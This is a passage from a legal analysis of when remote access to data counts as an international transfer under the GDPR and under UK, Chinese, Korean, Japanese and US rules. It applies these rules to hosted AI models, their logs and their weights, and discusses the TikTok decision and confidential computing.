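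A foreign recipient cannot always claim that coded data is anonymous in its hands. PPC Land's *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers* quotes the Court on recipients who pass the data on. People count as identifiable if it cannot be ruled out that the next recipient has reasonable means of identifying them. The EDPB's draft lists foreign intelligence agencies among those whose ability to identify people may be relevant, and it does not treat a contractual ban on identification as equivalent to a legal one. The risk of government access can therefore also be a reason to treat coded data as personal. Free text is especially hard to make anonymous, because an unusual accident, a date and a town may identify a claimant without a name.

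### The proposal to change the definition

The European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) reproduces the proposed text, under which information would not be personal for an entity that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal for that entity merely because a later recipient could identify the person. On its face, a foreign processor that received only coded prompts could rely on this wording. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS objected that the proposal went further than the judgment and would narrow the scope of the GDPR.

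The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its own position on 21 October. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council would keep the current definition and add an Article 25a on pseudonymised data. The law firm reads the article as following the judgment and the EDPB's draft, so the same data could be personal for a controller and its processors but not for an independent recipient. If so, the article would do little to help a provider that handles prompts on its customers' behalf.

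The privacy group noyb expects a larger effect. It warns that user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data was personal, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The change is not yet law. In late November 2026, negotiators were still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

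### Do the weights contain personal data?

The weights do not hold the insurer's claims, but developers train large models on text that includes a lot of information about people. If some of that information remains in the weights, sending the weights to a company abroad could transfer it, and so could letting foreign customers query the model.

The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that language models store no personal data. A model splits text into short fragments called tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". It holds only the mathematical relationships that make one token likely to follow another. In the Court's case law, identifiers such as IP addresses and vehicle numbers are personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property. The authority argued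 that tokens and their relationships do not point to either.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) knew that researchers had extracted training text from models, but doubted that this changed the legal position. Identification counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort. One research team had spent about $200 on 25 million queries, but HmbBfDI pointed out that this figure left out the researchers' expertise and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. Bypassing a developer's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany. On this view, data protection law covers a model's prompts and outputs but not the mere storage of the model. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

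The EDPB reached a different conclusion five months later, after the Irish authority asked for its view. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. Some models are designed to provide personal data, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice, and these are never anonymous. Other models may have absorbed personal data into their parameters without anyone intending it. Such a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

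- that someone could extract personal data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident.

Authorities must consider the means reasonably likely to be used by the developer and by others, including people who were not meant to have access. If a model passes tests against known attacks, this shows only that it resists those attacks.

The EDPB's approach is more persuasive. Information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form that only a machine can use, although Hamburg is right that nobody can find a record about Mia Müller by looking through the weights. Hamburg also stressed that no key can restore the whole training set, but this does not help someone whose own details can be recovered.

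More recent evidence also weakens Hamburg's position. In July 2025 Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), said that large language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang tested four commercial models and recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from one, most of it from two others, and only about 4% from the fourth. This seems inconsistent with the idea that weights keep only general patterns of language. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary people, because copies of a famous book are all over the internet and most people's details are not. Still, the EDPB's test covers every person in the training data. A general-purpose model that reliably gives a politician's date of birth would seem to fail it, even if it has retained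 nothing about most other people.

The Irish authority did not ask about transfers, so the consequences for Chapter V have to be worked out from the criteria. If a French developer sends weights that are not anonymous to a separate company in the US, this appears to meet all three criteria. The American company can examine the weights directly, and the developer's filters on the hosted model do not protect the copy. The risk is greatest when a customer has further trained a model on its own records. If the insurer did this with its claims, it should treat sending a copy abroad as a transfer of those claims. Chapter V does not restrict the US parent from sending weights to its Irish subsidiary, because those weights are entering the EEA.

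Whether a foreign customer's queries involve a transfer is harder to decide, but it seems better to look at the model's output than at the customer's access. If an answer gives a foreign company personal data about someone in the training set, that answer may be a transfer. One could argue that opening the account is already a transfer because it makes everything extractable from the model available to the customer, just as a support account makes a log available. But a support contractor can open a chosen file, whereas a customer gets whatever the model generates, and the provider may block attempts at extraction. Treating every foreign account as a transfer of the training data would also come close to the result that the Court avoided in Lindqvist.

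### Classification of each act

In the table, "provider" means the company that runs the model, and the Irish subsidiary is the one in the Dutch insurer's example.

| Act | Exporter | Importer | Transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A consumer types her own details into a foreign chatbot with no EU company | None | None | No | She supplies her own data |
| That chatbot's provider passes her chat to a separate company outside the EEA | Provider | The other company | Yes | The GDPR binds a provider that targets people in the EU |
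| A consumer types in her brother's details | None | None | Probably not | The GDPR does not cover household activity |
| An employee pastes a customer's file into a foreign chatbot | Employer | Provider | Probably | An employee is part of the employer |
| The insurer sends a claim to Frankfurt | None | None | No | The Irish subsidiary is in the EEA |
| The Irish subsidiary runs the prompt on its US affiliate's machines | Irish subsidiary | US affiliate | Yes | The affiliate is a separate company |
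| The insurer's employee reads the output on a trip abroad | None | None | No | There is no separate importer |
| A Mexican retailer receives its customers' data in output from Frankfurt | Irish subsidiary | Retailer | Yes | An EU processor is returning data to a foreign controller |
| An engineer at the US parent opens a log | Irish subsidiary | US parent | Yes | Viewing the data on a screen is enough |
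| The contractor in India opens a log | Irish subsidiary, or the US parent if it hired the contractor | Contractor | Yes | The contractor is a separate processor |
| An agent sends a claimant's name to a tool in the US | The company that supplied or connected the tool | The tool's operator | Yes | The agent acts on a company's behalf |
| A hospital sends coded records to an independent institute abroad that cannot identify anyone | Hospital | Institute | Unsettled | The data is personal for the hospital but perhaps not for the institute |
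| A French developer sends weights to a US company | Developer | US company | Yes, unless the model is anonymous | The recipient may be able to extract personal data |
| A foreign company queries a model hosted in the EEA | Provider | The foreign company | Probably only if the output contains personal data | The customer receives the output but not the weights |

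## What must a company do once remote access is a transfer?

A transfer is lawful only if it meets the conditions in Chapter V. The EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020*, finalised in June 2021, set out the steps. A company maps its transfers, chooses a transfer tool, and checks whether the destination's law and practice would undermine that tool. If they would, it adds protective measures, completes any formalities those measures require, and repeats the check from time to time. If the data would still lack protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, the company must stop the transfer or not start it.

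### Mapping who can see the data

The Dutch insurer needs a list of the companies whose staff can open its claims. For each one, it should record where those staff work, what they can open and who hired them. The list would include the US parent, whose engineers can read logs and perhaps live claims during a repair, and the support contractor in India. If the insurer's agent uses outside tools, their operators belong on the list too.

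A provider's published list of subcontractors is a starting point, but an entry such as "customer support, India" does not show whether the staff can open prompts or only billing records, so the insurer has to ask. It may find that some access is unnecessary. If the contractor only answers questions about invoices, for example, the provider can remove its access to claims, and that transfer then needs no further work.

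### Choosing a transfer tool

The easiest tool to use is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. A company relying on one doesn't have to make its own assessment of the country's law. In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2025) listed 15 countries and territories with such decisions, including the UK, Japan, South Korea and the US. India, China and the Philippines were not among them. The US decision covers only companies that certify under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

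For other destinations, companies mostly use standard contractual clauses or, within a group, binding corporate rules. If the Irish subsidiary hired the contractor in India, the two would sign the processor-to-processor version of the clauses. If the US parent hired it, the parent's certification would not cover India, and the parent would need a contract requiring the contractor to provide the same protection.

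The GDPR also has exceptions, such as when a person has explicitly consented or a contract with that person requires the transfer. The EDPB reads these exceptions narrowly, as meant mainly for occasional transfers, so they are a poor basis for a support desk that opens logs every day. The Dutch authority rejected Uber's attempt to rely on the contract exceptions.

### Why the contract is not enough

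Standard contractual clauses bind the company that receives the data but not that company's government. The Court of Justice dealt with this weakness in July 2020 in *Schrems II*, which began when the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers from Ireland to the US.

The Court annulled Privacy Shield, the adequacy arrangement then in force for the US. It had annulled the previous one, Safe Harbor, in 2015. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), it annulled both because US surveillance did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress.

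The Court upheld the standard clauses, even though no contract between companies can restrain a foreign intelligence agency, on the condition that companies check whether the clauses work. As the Data Protection Commission (2025) summarises the judgment, a company that relies on the clauses must verify that the data has essentially equivalent protection, and must suspend or end the transfer if it cannot guarantee this. The judgment kept the most widely used transfer tool, but it left individual companies to assess foreign surveillance law, which the European Commission does with far more resources when it makes an adequacy decision.

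### The framework for transfers to the US

The Data Privacy Framework is the third arrangement for transfers to the US. It depends on a presidential order that limits intelligence agencies' access to data to what is necessary and proportionate for national security. The order also provides for a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. If the US parent in the insurer's example has certified under the framework, the Irish subsidiary can let the parent's engineers open logs without standard clauses or an assessment of US law.

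Philippe Latombe, a French politician, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision on the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, but the court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers* (2025) explains that the US did not have to offer identical protection. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *EU General Court upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, the General Court held that US agencies did not need prior authorisation for bulk collection (gathering data in large quantities without individual targets) if a court could review it afterwards. It also held that the Data Protection Review Court provided that review.

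Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, asking the Court of Justice to set aside the judgment and annul the Commission's decision (Court of Justice, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The appeal does not suspend the framework, so certified companies can keep using it unless the Court rules for him.

*The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) calls the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington. One such change came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Mondaq's *June Data Wrap* (2026) warns that the ruling could undermine the framework, because the European Commission relied partly on independent US bodies. It adds that the independence of the Data Protection Review Court may also be in doubt.

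The ruling may affect Latombe's appeal less than it affects the framework afterwards. The FTC polices companies' promises under the framework, whereas the Court of Justice's objections in 2015 and 2020 were about surveillance. EU courts also judge a decision on the facts when it was adopted, and the Commission adopted this one in July 2023. But the Commission must keep monitoring US law, and it can suspend or repeal its decision if the protection weakens.

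Some companies sign standard clauses with American recipients as a fallback. The clauses would help if the framework were invalidated for a reason specific to it. But if the Court of Justice again found fault with US surveillance law, companies using the clauses would have to address the same problem in their own assessments.

### Assessing the destination's law and practice

If the Irish subsidiary hired the contractor in India, the subsidiary is the exporter and has to do the assessment, but the insurer, as controller, should read the result. The assessment needs to establish which authorities could order the contractor to log in or hand over what its staff see, what limits apply to such orders, and whether a claimant in the Netherlands could challenge one.

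According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2021), the final recommendations emphasise how foreign authorities behave in practice and allow companies to consider the importer's experience. Under the EDPB's approach, a company that finds a problematic law can suspend the transfer, add protective measures, or proceed without them if it can demonstrate and document that it has no reason to believe the authorities will apply the law to its data and its importer.

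That last option is useful but hard to prove. A contractor may truthfully say that no authority has ever asked it for data, but it would say the same if the law required it to keep requests secret. The EDPB therefore expects other reliable information to support the importer's account. Authorities may also be able to obtain data without involving the importer, for instance by tapping a cable, and the importer would then have no experience to report.

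### The TikTok decision

The most important decision on remote access so far concerns TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. TikTok's Irish company was the controller for users in the EEA. It told the DPC that it kept their data on servers in the US and Singapore, not in China, but that ByteDance staff in China could access it remotely. The staff's work included data analysis, customer support, and research and development, according to Mondaq.

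The DPC began its inquiry in September 2021 and issued its decision on 30 April 2025. The decision covered access between 29 July 2020 and 17 May 2023. Nobody disputed that this access was a transfer. China has no adequacy decision, so TikTok relied on standard clauses and additional measures, including secure and authorised remote access.

In its own assessment, TikTok accepted that parts of Chinese law prevented a finding of essential equivalence. The laws it considered included those on counter-terrorism, counter-espionage, cybersecurity and national intelligence. TikTok argued that they did not matter here because Chinese law was territorial, so the authorities could not lawfully compel anyone in China to provide data stored elsewhere.

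The DPC rejected this because staff who opened the data were processing it on computers in China, if only briefly. Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* explains that TikTok had not addressed the possibility that Chinese authorities could obtain the data during that time. TikTok had therefore failed to verify, guarantee and demonstrate equivalent protection, and the DPC did not need to prove that the authorities had obtained any data.

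The DPC also found that TikTok's October 2021 privacy policy had not told users enough, because it did not name China or mention that staff there had remote access to data in Singapore and the US. TikTok corrected this in December 2022. The DPC fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for the privacy policy, a total of €530 million. It also gave TikTok six months from the end of the appeal period to bring its processing into compliance, and ordered it to suspend the transfers. Any European data that was in China because of remote access when the order took effect could no longer be processed there. No other European authority objected to the draft decision.

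In April 2025, just before the decision, TikTok corrected its evidence to the Data Protection Commission (DPC). It said it had discovered in February that some European users' data had been stored on servers in China, and that it had since deleted the data. The decision covers only remote access, but on 4 July 2025 the DPC opened a separate inquiry into the storage. Throughout the first inquiry, which lasted more than three years, TikTok had incorrectly told the DPC that it did not store the data in China. This is a good reason for companies to check their map of transfers against the systems themselves.

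### The appeal

TikTok appealed, and in November 2025 Ireland's High Court put the suspension and compliance orders on hold. The conditions included telling users about the decision in clear language, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. The DPC challenged the hold, and Matheson's *Raising the bar* explains that the dispute was over whether Irish or EU law set the test for granting one. The Supreme Court dismissed the challenge on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal and continued stay* (2026).

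On 3 June 2026, the High Court upheld both findings of infringement in the main appeal. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning. TikTok argued that a controller only had to satisfy itself that the protection was adequate. The court replied that a duty to carry out an assessment means the assessment must be adequate, and that a regulator may examine whether it demonstrates what the company says it does. The regulator can find an infringement because of a gap in the company's assessment, without studying the foreign law itself.

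The High Court found that the DPC had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law. The DPC had also concluded, without giving its basis, that Project Clover, TikTok's programme of pseudonymisation and other privacy measures, did not justify a different remedy. Because these errors might have affected the orders, the court set them aside and sent the question back to the DPC. By the end of June the DPC was reconsidering the transfer ban, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

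It is safer to treat the infringements as upheld and the amount of the fines as unsettled. Mondaq reported that the High Court had upheld the fine on 3 June, but the judge dealt with the fines in a separate judgment on 30 June, *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner* (Mulcahy, 2026). Two weeks later, *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court* (Newman, 2026) described the Irish court's decision on the €530 million as still to come, with guidance expected from the EU's highest court.

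The closest parallel for a hosted model is the contractor in India. Keeping the logs in Frankfurt would not resolve the concerns about Indian law, just as keeping servers in Singapore did not resolve those about Chinese law. The High Court's approach is demanding, because a company can break the GDPR through a poor assessment even if no government ever takes an interest in its data. But there is a reasonable case for it, because the company chose to give foreign staff access, and people whose data a foreign agency secretly read would probably never be able to prove it.

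### The problem of readable data

Technical measures matter most where foreign law is the problem. Mondaq's *EDPB releases recommendations for supplementary measures for transfers of personal data*, which covers the 2020 draft, reports the EDPB's view that contractual and organisational measures are usually not enough on their own. A contractor's promise to resist government requests gives little protection if the contractor loses in court.

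Encryption works well for storage. If the insurer keeps an encrypted backup abroad and it alone holds the keys, inside the EEA, the foreign storage company has nothing readable to hand over. The EDPB accepts this as an effective measure, provided the encryption is strong enough to resist the foreign authorities. Encrypting data on its way to a server also works against interception.

A hosted model is harder to protect because it must normally work on readable text. The insurer's software encrypts the claim before sending it, but the provider decrypts it so the model can summarize it. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are too slow for ordinary use with large models. So whoever controls the machine can usually read the claim while the model processes it.

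Two scenarios in the EDPB's recommendations cover most of the insurer's arrangements. In Use Case 6, a company uses a cloud provider abroad that needs readable data to do its job. In Use Case 7, a company gives a business abroad, often in the same group, remote access to readable data for shared business purposes. The EDPB could not envisage an effective technical measure for either case if the foreign authorities' powers exceed what is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society and the authorities use those powers in practice on such data. Encryption in transit and in storage does not help if the importer holds the keys.

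These conclusions depend on what powers the recipient country's law gives its authorities. If that law is acceptable, or an adequacy decision covers the recipient, a provider may process readable prompts abroad. If the law is excessive and applied in practice, the insurer has to change what the recipient can see. It could replace names with codes before sending a claim and keep the list that matches them in the Netherlands. The EDPB accepts this if the foreign authorities could not identify anyone by combining the coded text with other information they may hold. That condition is hard to meet for a detailed accident report.

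If no measure works, the transfer must stop. For a support contractor, this means closing its accounts and having it return or delete anything it has saved. The insurer may then get slower support at night, or none. The recommendations make no exception for convenient or cheap services.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is the technology most likely to change this conclusion. It processes data in a protected part of a chip, which encrypts the memory it uses with keys that the machine's operator does not hold. Before sending a claim, the insurer's software requests a signed statement from the chip identifying the program running inside. It checks the statement against a version the insurer trusts, and only then encrypts the claim with a key that the protected program can use. The model processes the claim inside and encrypts the summary before it leaves. An engineer with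 full control of the surrounding machine should see only encrypted data.

Use Case 6 assumes that the provider needs access to readable data. With confidential computing, the program needs that access but the provider's staff may not, so a well-designed system could fall outside the scenario. The EDPB did not rule out that later technology might achieve the same purpose without access to readable data. Sending the claim to protected hardware in a third country would still be a transfer if a separate company there operates the hardware. The hardware would be a protective measure for that transfer.

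The provider writes the program and may update it every week. A signed statement that the latest version is running proves little if that version copies prompts to a log, so the insurer, or an independent expert it trusts, has to be able to inspect each version. They must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Physical attacks are also a concern when the machine is in the country whose government the company is worried about, because that government may be able to order the data centre to let government technicians in.

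Confidential computing also doesn't protect data that a person has to read. If an automated check flags a claim and sends it to a reviewer in the Philippines, the claim leaves the protected hardware and appears on the reviewer's screen, which is Use Case 7. The technology could therefore change the answer for running a model abroad, but it helps little with foreign support and abuse monitoring.

### What regional hosting removes

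The insurer can avoid much of this work by preventing transfers, which is the main legal value of data residency. The large providers' residency promises differ most in what they cover besides storage.

To keep both storage and inference in Europe, the insurer could use OpenAI's developer service, or the models in Microsoft's cloud without the "Global" option. Anthropic's own service has no European setting, so the insurer would have to buy Claude through a cloud company such as AWS. Google's cloud also lets customers choose the region where requests run for many of its models, but not through its global endpoint.

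Abuse monitoring often weakens these promises. The restricted logging that OpenAI requires for regions outside the US may help the insurer more than the region itself, because reviewers cannot later read content that OpenAI does not log. ChatGPT Business customers do not get this benefit, because their safety data stays in the US. Microsoft's reviewers for models deployed in the EEA are also in the EEA. An insurer using Anthropic's newest models on Bedrock would need to know where the AWS staff who read flagged requests are located, even though the logs stay in the region where the model ran.

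Support is the hardest part to confine to a region because providers rely on specialists in several time zones. Microsoft's virtual desktops, which resemble the secure access TikTok described, make copying harder. This strengthens an assessment but does not replace it.

Approval controls go further by letting the customer decide on each request. An engineer who needs to see a customer's data must give a reason, the customer accepts or refuses, and any access expires after a set time. Microsoft offers this for many services, and Google Cloud has a similar control called Access Approval. If the insurer refuses, the engineer sees nothing and there is no transfer, but if it accepts a request from the US or India, that access is a transfer and needs a transfer tool like any other. The insurer should also check the exclusions. Microsoft's control, for instance, does not cover some emergencies or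 legal demands from authorities, and legal demands are the case that matters most under Chapter V.

The table applies each kind of promise to the insurer's example and assumes that the provider keeps it.

| Promise | Access it removes | Access that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Storage in the EEA | Logs saved on a US affiliate's servers | Prompts processed abroad; engineers and the contractor opening logs remotely |
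| Inference in the EEA | Prompts processed on a US affiliate's machines | Remote support, foreign reviewers and outside tools |
| No retention of prompts or outputs | Staff reading old claims in logs | Live access during a repair |
| The insurer's approval for each support request | Any access the insurer refuses | Approved access, and whatever the control excludes |
| Abuse reviewers in the EEA | A foreign reviewer reading flagged claims | Engineers and the contractor opening claims for support |
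| All staff with access to claims in the EEA | The US engineers and the contractor in India | Outside tools, and disclosure under a foreign order |
| Confidential computing in Frankfurt | An engineer reading claims from the machine's memory | Anything the program sends to logs, reviewers or tools |

To avoid routine transfers, an insurer would have to keep inference, storage and everyone with access to claims in the EEA, and keep personal data out of requests to foreign tools. A foreign parent could still receive an order from its own government, but that possibility alone is not a transfer, as in the EDPB's Danish example.

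## How do other countries treat remote access to data?

The UK, China, South Korea, Japan and the US also restrict cross-border access to data, but each differs from the EU on at least one of three points: whether the rules cover viewing data without copying it, whether the viewer must work for a separate legal entity, and whether the rules cover an account before anyone has used it.

### United Kingdom

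The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its test for transfers is close to the EDPB's. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, says in *Are we making a restricted transfer?* that an organisation makes a "restricted transfer" if the UK GDPR applies to its processing and it initiates a transfer to a legally separate organisation outside the UK. Letting someone see data counts as a transfer, even if nothing is sent. In the ICO's *A brief guide to international transfers* (2026), for example, a British business makes a restricted transfer when it lets a customer service company in India open data on its systems.

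The ICO is clearer than the EDPB about unused accounts. In one of its examples, an Indian company maintains a British business's servers over a VPN, an encrypted connection to a private network. The restricted transfer takes place when the Indian company accesses the data, so an account that nobody uses is not a transfer. However, the business must have a transfer tool in place from the moment it makes the data accessible.

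Employees abroad count as part of their employer, as in the EU, but a self-employed contractor doing the same job is a separate legal entity. Giving the contractor remote access to data is therefore a restricted transfer.

The ICO also answers some questions that are unsettled in the EU. If an American provider with no European company rents servers in London, a British customer that sends it prompts makes a restricted transfer, because the ICO looks at where the receiving company is established, not where the servers are. If a British company runs a model on its own servers in Texas, its customers make no restricted transfer. Like the rule on employees, this result depends on legal form, since a US court can still reach the machines in Texas.

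When an organisation sends coded data to a processor, such as a support contractor, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) treats the data as personal if the sender can identify the people in it. Replacing names with codes therefore does not prevent a restricted transfer. If the recipient is independent and cannot identify anyone, the data may be anonymous in its hands, in which case sending it is not a restricted transfer.

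British and EU law lead to opposite results for the Mexican retailer that uses a model hosted in Frankfurt. The EDPB treats the model's replies as transfers to Mexico. If the processor were British, the ICO would see no restricted transfer, because the retailer, not the processor, would have initiated the return of its own data.

Who initiates a transfer also determines who is responsible for it. Suppose a British insurer buys a hosted model from a British provider, which has chosen an Indian company for support. The provider initiates the transfer, so it must comply with the transfer rules, even though the insurer authorised the arrangement. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the insurer would share that responsibility.

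The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* did not change this test, but it changed the standard of protection a destination must meet. Since 5 February 2026, a company that relies on contract clauses must conclude, "acting reasonably and proportionately", that protection after the transfer would not be "materially lower" than in the UK. This seems to leave companies more room for judgment than the EU's standard of essential equivalence, particularly because what is reasonable depends partly on the nature and volume of the data. A company that lets an engineer see a few support tickets could probably justify a shorter assessment than one that exports a whole database.

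The Act also lets the government approve transfers to a country based on the recipient, the data or the means of transfer. Ministers could in principle approve viewing data on a locked-down screen while leaving bulk copying subject to the ordinary rules.

### China

China restricts exports of personal information and of "important data", meaning data that could harm national security, the economy or public safety if leaked. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has said that other data may leave the country freely, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer in April and May* (2025).

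The CAC's 2022 guide, reproduced in Chinese and English in Mondaq's *Guidelines for Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Applications (1st Edition)*, defines an outbound transfer broadly. Data stored in China counts as transferred if institutions, organisations or individuals abroad can query, retrieve, download or export it. Because the list includes querying, viewing the data is enough, even without downloading it.

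The word "can" suggests that unused access counts. Duan, Cai and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun describe the test as whether a company has given someone abroad a right of access, which would be true from the day it opened the account. The guide also doesn't require the recipient to be a separate legal entity. A Shanghai company's employee in Singapore is an individual abroad who can query its data, so on a literal reading the company makes an outbound transfer. It is less clear whether the CAC would say the same of an employee on a three-day business trip.

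The second edition of the guide, from 2024, expanded what counts as an outbound transfer to include foreign companies' handling, from abroad, of the personal information of people in China. If a woman in Shanghai types her symptoms into a foreign chatbot, this may therefore count as an outbound transfer. The EDPB's guidelines do not treat it as a transfer when a woman in Milan does the same.

Geopolitechs' *China presented a gift to foreign executives by loosening data export rules* (2024) describes three routes for companies to transfer data out of China. The first is a security assessment, in which the company assesses the legality, necessity and risks of the transfer and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) then decides whether to approve it. The second is a standard contract with the foreign recipient, and the third is certification by an approved body. Under the rules of 22 March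 2024, the route depends mainly on how many people's data the company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

| Data sent abroad | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Any important data | Security assessment |
| Personal information of 1 million people or more, or sensitive information of 10,000 or more | Security assessment |
| Personal information of 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information of fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification |
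| Personal information of fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | None of the three |

Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment regardless of the number. Sensitive information, including health and financial records, has no minimum, so a single medical record in a log can require a contract or certification.

The 2024 rules also exempt some transfers regardless of size. These include transfers needed to perform a contract with the person concerned (such as a hotel booking), manage staff across borders, or protect someone's life or property in an emergency. Another exemption covers personal information that a company collected abroad, processed in China and sent out again without adding any Chinese data. The Mexican retailer could use this exemption if its model ran in Shanghai. None of these exemptions obviously covers an engineer abroad who opens Chinese customers'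 prompts to find a fault.

Important data is harder to plan for because a company may not know it has any. In its May 2025 answers, the CAC said it would not penalise a company for failing to identify important data if no standard existed for its sector and nobody had notified the company, according to China Briefing's *Cross-Border Data Transfers Official Q&A (II)*.

China's detailed rules on certification took effect on 1 January 2026. Certification is open to companies in the same size range as those that can use the standard contract, and a certificate lasts three years. It is particularly useful to foreign companies that collect data directly from people in China, because they would otherwise need a contract and have nobody to sign it with. These companies can apply through a representative in China.

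### South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act explicitly covers remote viewing. Article 28-8, in the English text given in Prighter's *Cross-Border Transfer of Personal Information*, defines a transfer as cross-border "provision (including inquiry), entrusted processing, or storage". "Inquiry" here means looking data up, so a company abroad that only views a record has received a transfer.

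The article doesn't specify whether the recipient must be a separate legal entity. Providing data and entrusting it to someone both suggest a second party, but storing it doesn't, since a company can use its own servers abroad. It is also unclear whether unused access counts as a transfer. The article refers to looking data up, whereas the Chinese guide refers to being able to look it up, so the Korean wording gives less support to treating a dormant account as a transfer.

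A company can transfer personal data abroad with the person's separate consent or on one of several other grounds. One of these applies when a contract with the person makes it necessary to entrust processing or storage to a company abroad, but it covers only those two activities, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). A support contractor that opens logs on the provider's instructions may qualify, but a foreign company that wants the same logs for its own research would need consent or another ground. Chambers adds that certification of the foreign recipient is also a legal ground, but that the regulator had not yet recognised a case.

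The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), applied the transfer rules to a hosted model when it investigated DeepSeek. In April 2025 it announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the US without getting consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. One of the Chinese companies, the ByteDance affiliate Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, had received the text of users' prompts and information about their devices and networks.

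DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services to improve security and the user interface, and that it had stopped sending prompts on 10 April. The PIPC considered sending the prompts unnecessary and recommended that DeepSeek have those already sent destroyed. DeepSeek had suspended downloads of its app in South Korea in February, and they resumed in late April.

This finding and the Berlin authority's complaint both concerned what DeepSeek did with prompts after receiving them, but the PIPC named the recipient, which makes its case easier to follow.

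The PIPC can also act against a model built with transferred data. In January 2025, it sanctioned the payment company Kakao Pay for sending data on about 40 million users to Alipay in Singapore without the users' consent. Law.asia describes the sanction as one of the PIPC's largest to date. The PIPC fined Kakao Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the credit-scoring model it had built with the data, which would have preserved much of the data's value even if Alipay had deleted the original records.

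### Japan

Japanese law generally requires a person's consent to "provide" their personal data to a third party abroad, unless Japan has recognised the destination's protection as equivalent or the recipient has equivalent safeguards. Storing data with a foreign cloud company does not always count as providing it. In Kimura's talk on the rules for using cloud services (2023), an official of the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), explained that it depends on whether the cloud company is meant to handle the data. The company is not meant to if its contract rules out handling the stored data and it has suitable access controls.

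Under Japan's rule, which lawyers call the cloud exception, a provider that stores data without accessing it is not treated as receiving it. In the EU, by contrast, storage alone can count as a transfer. Because the provider's government could order it to access the data, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) requires a company that relies on the exception to protect the data and take account of the legal environment in the country where it is stored.

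A provider can lose the exception by keeping too much access to customers' data. On 25 March 2024, the PPC published its action against MK System, a cloud company, and a warning to other providers, according to Idenuma's newsletter for the law firm Miyake (2024). MK System's software held records on the employees of its customers' clients. The PPC found that the company handled this data, because its terms let it monitor and analyse data when it judged this necessary for maintenance, it had a maintenance account that could open the data without technical restrictions, and it had worked on customers' data with their agreement. Many providers of hosted models have similar terms for repairs and abuse monitoring.

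It is also hard to say that a model doesn't handle a prompt when it has to process the text to answer. Matsuo's 2024 paper on generative AI and Japan's privacy law examines whether the cloud exception can apply to such services. One could argue that automatic processing is like a database running a search, and that handling begins only when the provider uses the text for its own purposes. The PPC gave this argument some support in June 2023, when it warned businesses that entering personal data into generative AI services without consent may be unlawful if the provider uses the data for anything other than producing the response, such as training. But the PPC did not say that every other use falls within the exception. A foreign reviewer's access to flagged prompts would be hard to fit within it in any case.

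Moving data within one company is not provision to a third party. Kimura's example is a Japanese branch that sends data to a server at the same company's foreign branch.

### The US Data Security Program

The US has no general federal law on sending personal data abroad, but since April 2025 the Justice Department has restricted access from six countries to Americans' data. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rules, known as the Data Security Program, are in 28 CFR Part 202 and appeared in the Federal Register as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). All parts of the program have been in effect since 6 October 2025, according to White & Case (2026).

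The program defines "access" as logical or physical access, including the ability to obtain, read, copy, decrypt, edit or otherwise view data in any form. Someone who is able to view data therefore has access to it, even if they never view it.

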